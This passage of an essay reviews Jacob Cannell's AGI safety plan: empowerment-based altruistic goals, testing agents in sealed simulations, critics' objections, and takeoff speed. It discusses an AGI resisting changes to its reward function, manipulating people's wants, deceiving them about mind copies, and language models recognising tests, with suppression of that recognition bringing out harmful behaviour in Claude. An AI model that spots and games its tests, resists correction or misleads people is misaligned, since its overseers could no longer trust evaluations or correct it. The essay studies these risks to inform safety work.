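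where E is empowerment, j stands for each of the other agents, wⱼ is the weight that agent receives, and λ rises from 0 to 1 as the learner matures. Cannell would give more weight to agents that are altruistic themselves. If λ rises too early, the learner may never understand the world or other agents well enough. If it rises too late, the learner may already be powerful and selfish. Cannell thinks this balance is the central difficulty in making such an AGI safe.

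The reward function also has to locate the learned models of other agents, a problem that proxy matching solves in his account of the brain. He thinks engineers have a shortcut that evolution lacked. They could raise a first group of agents, find the parts of their networks that represent other agents' goals, and install those parts as detectors in the next group. McCluskey is not sure that a reward function would be so easy to modify, and expects an AGI to resist the change if its developers wait too long.

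### How people would judge the agents

To measure altruism, builders would put agents in situations where the agents' interests conflict. Panels of people would watch and score each agent, and a narrow AI system would learn to predict their scores so that it could judge many more cases. The agents would never see the scores, so they could not learn to please the judges.

The judges could also search a record of the agents' thoughts. Byrnes supports this idea in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*. But he warns that his own inner monologue is full of invented terms that mean nothing to anyone else, so an agent's might be just as hard to follow.

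In the final test, one agent would acquire enough magic to decide the fate of its world. It could revive all the others and give them lasting power at the cost of its own life, or it could keep the power and leave them dead. Cannell would run several such worlds in parallel and let the losing agents choose which winner's world they wanted to be revived in. Their choices would provide a second measure of the winners' altruism.

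McCluskey thinks a simulated village would be enough to detect many kinds of psychopath, but not to find out how an AGI treats outsiders. A world with few resources might also make an agent less ambitious than it would be in ours. A reader of his review raised the more basic objection that the test is useful only if the other agents are intelligent and humanlike, and that nobody knows how to make such minds.

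The candidate AGIs could keep each other company, but then the test would measure only how they treat their own kind. Cannell would accept that to some extent, because he wants agents that learn to serve whoever is around them, whatever those others value. But if an agent's sympathy depends on how similar others are to it, the agent could pass every such test and still not care about people.

### Why the goal would be human empowerment

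Cannell doubts that an AGI could plan for the distant future by predicting exactly what people will want, because small errors in such predictions accumulate. He thinks it would do better to increase people's ability to get whatever they turn out to want. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* asks readers what they would like to become in a thousand or a million years. Cannell expects nearly all of them, whatever their values, to want more health, wealth and options. The same instrumental convergence makes a power-seeking AI dangerous, but here the AI would seek power on people's behalf.

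When actions have uncertain results, researchers define empowerment as

E = maximum, over ways of choosing actions, of I(A; S)

where A is the action, S is the situation that follows, and I is the mutual information between them, which measures how much knowing one tells us about the other. Suppose a person has two buttons, one to turn a lamp on and one to turn it off. If the lamp always obeys, the person has 1 bit of empowerment. If it does the opposite 11% of the time, the figure falls to about 0.5 bits, and if it ignores the buttons, it is zero.

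This definition counts options that a person does not know about, such as opening a door whose code nobody has told them. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) instead proposes a measure based on the range of goals people could actually reach, given what they know, what they expect others to do, and how well they reason.

Researchers have also applied the idea to language models. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* describes a way to train an assistant, using only text that people have written, to increase its user's ability to bring about the changes they want. In a trial, 18 participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time, and its acceptance rate was 31% higher. The goal can therefore produce a useful assistant, but such a small trial doesn't show what a much more powerful system would do with the same goal.

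### Options that people want to use up

Byrnes objects that people want options mainly to use them. A hundred dollars in the bank gives a person more choices than a hundred dollars spent on dinner, so an AGI that cared only about people's future options would oppose the dinner. It would also prefer people who did not want to spend the money, and might change what people want while helping them.

One of his examples is friendship. Suppose automated contracts helped people cooperate better than trust between friends does. The AGI might introduce the contracts and remove feelings of friendship. People would then be more empowered but would have lost something they valued for its own sake.

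Cannell answers that the AGI's goal could have a date. If it aimed to make people as empowered as possible in 2048, it would not care how they used their power in 2049. Byrnes agrees that this avoids his specific problem. More generally, Cannell would have the AGI learn what people want in the short term and rely on empowerment only for the long term. A simple version is

V = Σ γᵗ × u(t) + γʰ × E(h)

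where the sum runs over times t before some horizon h, u(t) is how well things go for people at time t by their own standards, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later times less weight. The dinner now counts for something. Cannell would also give the AGI a conservative idea of what a human is, so that it could not meet its goal by turning us into something else.

This repair is reasonable but gives up some of the simplicity that made empowerment attractive. The AGI now needs a good model of human enjoyment and a definition of humanity that still works after enormous changes in technology. Byrnes suspects that an AGI with a good enough idea of human flourishing would not need empowerment as a separate goal, since it would give people options whenever that helped them flourish.

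McCluskey believes that empowerment covers more than 95% of human activity, but he worries about the rest. He imagines an AGI that could copy people's minds into computers. Even if it loved everything it classified as human, and classified correctly in every easy test, it might press people to accept copies that left out something important. If it had also learned the human habit of wanting to look virtuous, it might try to convince them that the copies were perfect.

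### Whether good behaviour would carry over

A simbox has to differ from reality, since the agents must not learn about computers. Byrnes points out that the same training could therefore produce a well-behaved AGI in the simulation and a dangerous one outside it. Cannell's own view of learning makes this objection stronger. In the notation used earlier, the two minds are

M(simulated) = L(P, U, D(simulated))

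M(real) = L(P, U, D(real))

The design is the same in both cases, but the data is different, and Cannell considers the data decisive. A good result in a simbox is evidence for a design only if the altruism it produces does not depend much on the world the agent grows up in.

Cannell replies that people born in the year 2000 are about as well aligned with each other as people born 2,000 years earlier, although they grew up with very different technology. He expects any useful method to be at least as robust as the human brain. Parents in both periods loved their children, but all these people shared human drives, so the comparison is at least as much evidence that U matters as that changing D is harmless. How people treated outsiders varied much more, and an AGI might well see humans as outsiders.

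Byrnes still thinks simbox testing is an excellent idea and wants researchers to start preparing for it now. He would use it as "an extra layer of protection", to check designs that researchers already have good theoretical reasons to trust. A calculation with invented numbers shows why the theory matters. Suppose that every altruistic design passes the tests and that 10% of the others pass too. If researchers try designs more or less at random and only 1% are altruistic, the share of passing designs that are altruistic is

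0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 9%

If good theory raises the proportion of altruistic designs to 50% before testing, the share rises to 91%. Cannell answers that theory would be ideal, but that deep learning has mostly advanced by tinkering. That is fair as history, but an engineer who misjudges an image classifier can try again, and one who misjudges an AGI may not be able to.

### Agents that have read about simulations

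Cannell's plan also conflicts with the way companies now build AI. Language models learn from text that discusses computers, simulations, AI safety tests and often the reasons for keeping an AI ignorant of these things. Anthropic reported in 2025 that in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 expressed suspicion that it was being tested. The words "fake" and "fictional" in Claude's J-space suggest that models may also recognise a test without mentioning it.

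Cannell warned in 2022 against putting an AGI that had read much of the internet into a simulated world, because the test could be spoiled if the AGI knew it was in a simulation. He could propose raising an AGI from scratch because he expected it to need a different design from the language models of the time. A company that did this today would give up most of the knowledge that makes its models useful. Raising an AGI this way would also weaken Cannell's reason for expecting a humanlike mind, which is that AGI will grow up in human culture.

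Testers could partly address this problem in two ways. They could build a world much closer to ours and plant false opportunities in it, such as a software flaw that only appears to exist. They could also look inside a model for signs that it has recognised a test, and suppress them. Suppressing these signs brought out harmful behaviour in Claude, which suggests that this method can make a test more revealing. Neither method gives the assurance that Cannell wanted, because testers would have to find every clue, which is unnecessary if the agent has no concept of a simulation and so cannot recognise one.

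### What builders would owe the agents

Cannell acknowledges an ethical problem with his proposal, which is that agents capable of human-level thought would have to survive in a harsh world where many would die. He suggests that builders could avoid or fake some of the pain. Any agent with preferences will dislike some outcomes, but he thinks human suffering goes beyond this, because it can lead to suicide. An agent that wanted only to have options would never choose death, because death would leave it with none. If he is right, intelligence does not require suffering of the human kind, but altruism might if people learn to care about others' pain partly through their own, as Byrnes proposes in his sketch of sympathy.

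Cannell would also save every agent of moral worth so that someone could revive it later. He estimates that storing one would cost about $100 a year. Once computers are as efficient as brains, running one at 10 watts would use roughly 90 kilowatt-hours a year, or about $10 of electricity. Running 100 billion agents would then cost $1 trillion a year, a small part of the world economy.

His general rule is that we should treat simulated minds as we would want to be treated if we were simulated, but for now he gives priority to avoiding the danger of releasing an AGI that does not share our values. The rule does not fit well with a plan that depends on deceiving the agents about the nature of their world, since many people would want to know the truth about theirs.

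### Whether capability comes from content or design

Cannell's second conclusion about safety from universal learning concerns how fast AI will improve. In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether a single AI project could suddenly overtake the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could, because an AI that improved its own design would become better at making further improvements. He pointed out that a modest change from the brains of our ape ancestors had enormously expanded what humans could do. Hanson expected progress to come from many small innovations spread across the economy and from the slow accumulation of knowledge.

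Cannell sides with Hanson. If the brain uses a simple learning algorithm and gets its abilities from data and size, there may be no far better design for an AI to discover. The AI would then need more computers and experience to improve, which take time to acquire and which competitors can acquire too.

Part of the dispute is about feedback. Suppose the rate at which AI improves depends on how capable it already is:

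rate of improvement = r × Cᵖ

where C is capability and r is a constant. If p is 1, capability doubles at regular intervals. If p is less than 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before, and if p is more than 1, each takes less time. A runaway improvement needs p to stay above 1, and universal learning does not rule that out. An AI could design better chips or produce better training data without changing its basic algorithm.

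"Gradual" progress can also be fast. In the same essay, Cannell wrote that AGI might "appear suddenly" because large organisations would soon have enough computing power to train networks the size of a brain. His argument makes it less likely that one project will leap ahead through a secret insight, but it gives little assurance that society will have time to adapt.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 bears on the question but doesn't settle it. METR reported in 2025 that the length of tasks AI systems could complete, mostly in software, had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of faster growth from 2024. This looks more like rapid, continuous progress than a single jump. But Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in the same year that design had mattered a great deal. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard fell, and most of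 the fall they could explain came from replacing an older kind of network with the transformer. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing power used.

That result partly supports both sides. A single change of architecture was very important, as Yudkowsky would expect, but its benefits arrived over years as companies bought more computers. The feedback he predicted has also begun modestly. In 2026, for instance, Yang and colleagues used an AI system to carry out their research on training small language models. No one yet knows whether p is above 1, and past trends are a poor guide because people did nearly all the research that produced them.

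### If human drives are innate and complex

The plan relies mostly on experience to shape an AGI's motives, so it is weaker if motives depend on many innate drives. Builders would then have to find the right drives as well as the right world.

Researchers could use simboxes to search for the right social drives, but the search may take a lot of computation. If each drive is either present or absent, 5 drives (Byrnes's guess at Cannell's estimate) give 2⁵, or 32, combinations, while the 30 that Byrnes expects give 2³⁰, or about a billion. A sensible search would not try them all, but each trial involves raising a whole population of agents. McCluskey notes that evolution may have taken half a billion years to produce the genetic nudges behind human altruism, and he fears that repeating the search by trial and error would take too much computing power.

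Cannell answers that a cluster of 1,000 graphics processors could run 100 to 1,000 agents at once if they shared most of their memories and skills. McCluskey doubts that agents could share so much and still differ enough to test a wide range of instincts. Neuroscience could narrow the range of instincts to test, so the plan works better combined with Byrnes's proposal to learn how human social instincts work than as a substitute for it.

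The choice of human empowerment as a goal is easier to defend in one respect, because an AGI that wants to help people does not need most of their drives. Its builders might have to reproduce only the few behind concern for others. But if human values rest on many separate drives, an AGI without them would have to learn more about what people enjoy for its own sake, and would have more chances to get it wrong.

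The case for testing in simulation holds however many drives people have. Whether an AGI's motives come from its reward function, its upbringing or both, it is better to discover a bad combination in a sealed world than in ours. Complex drives would make such tests more necessary, since nobody could predict from the reward function alone what an agent would grow up to want.
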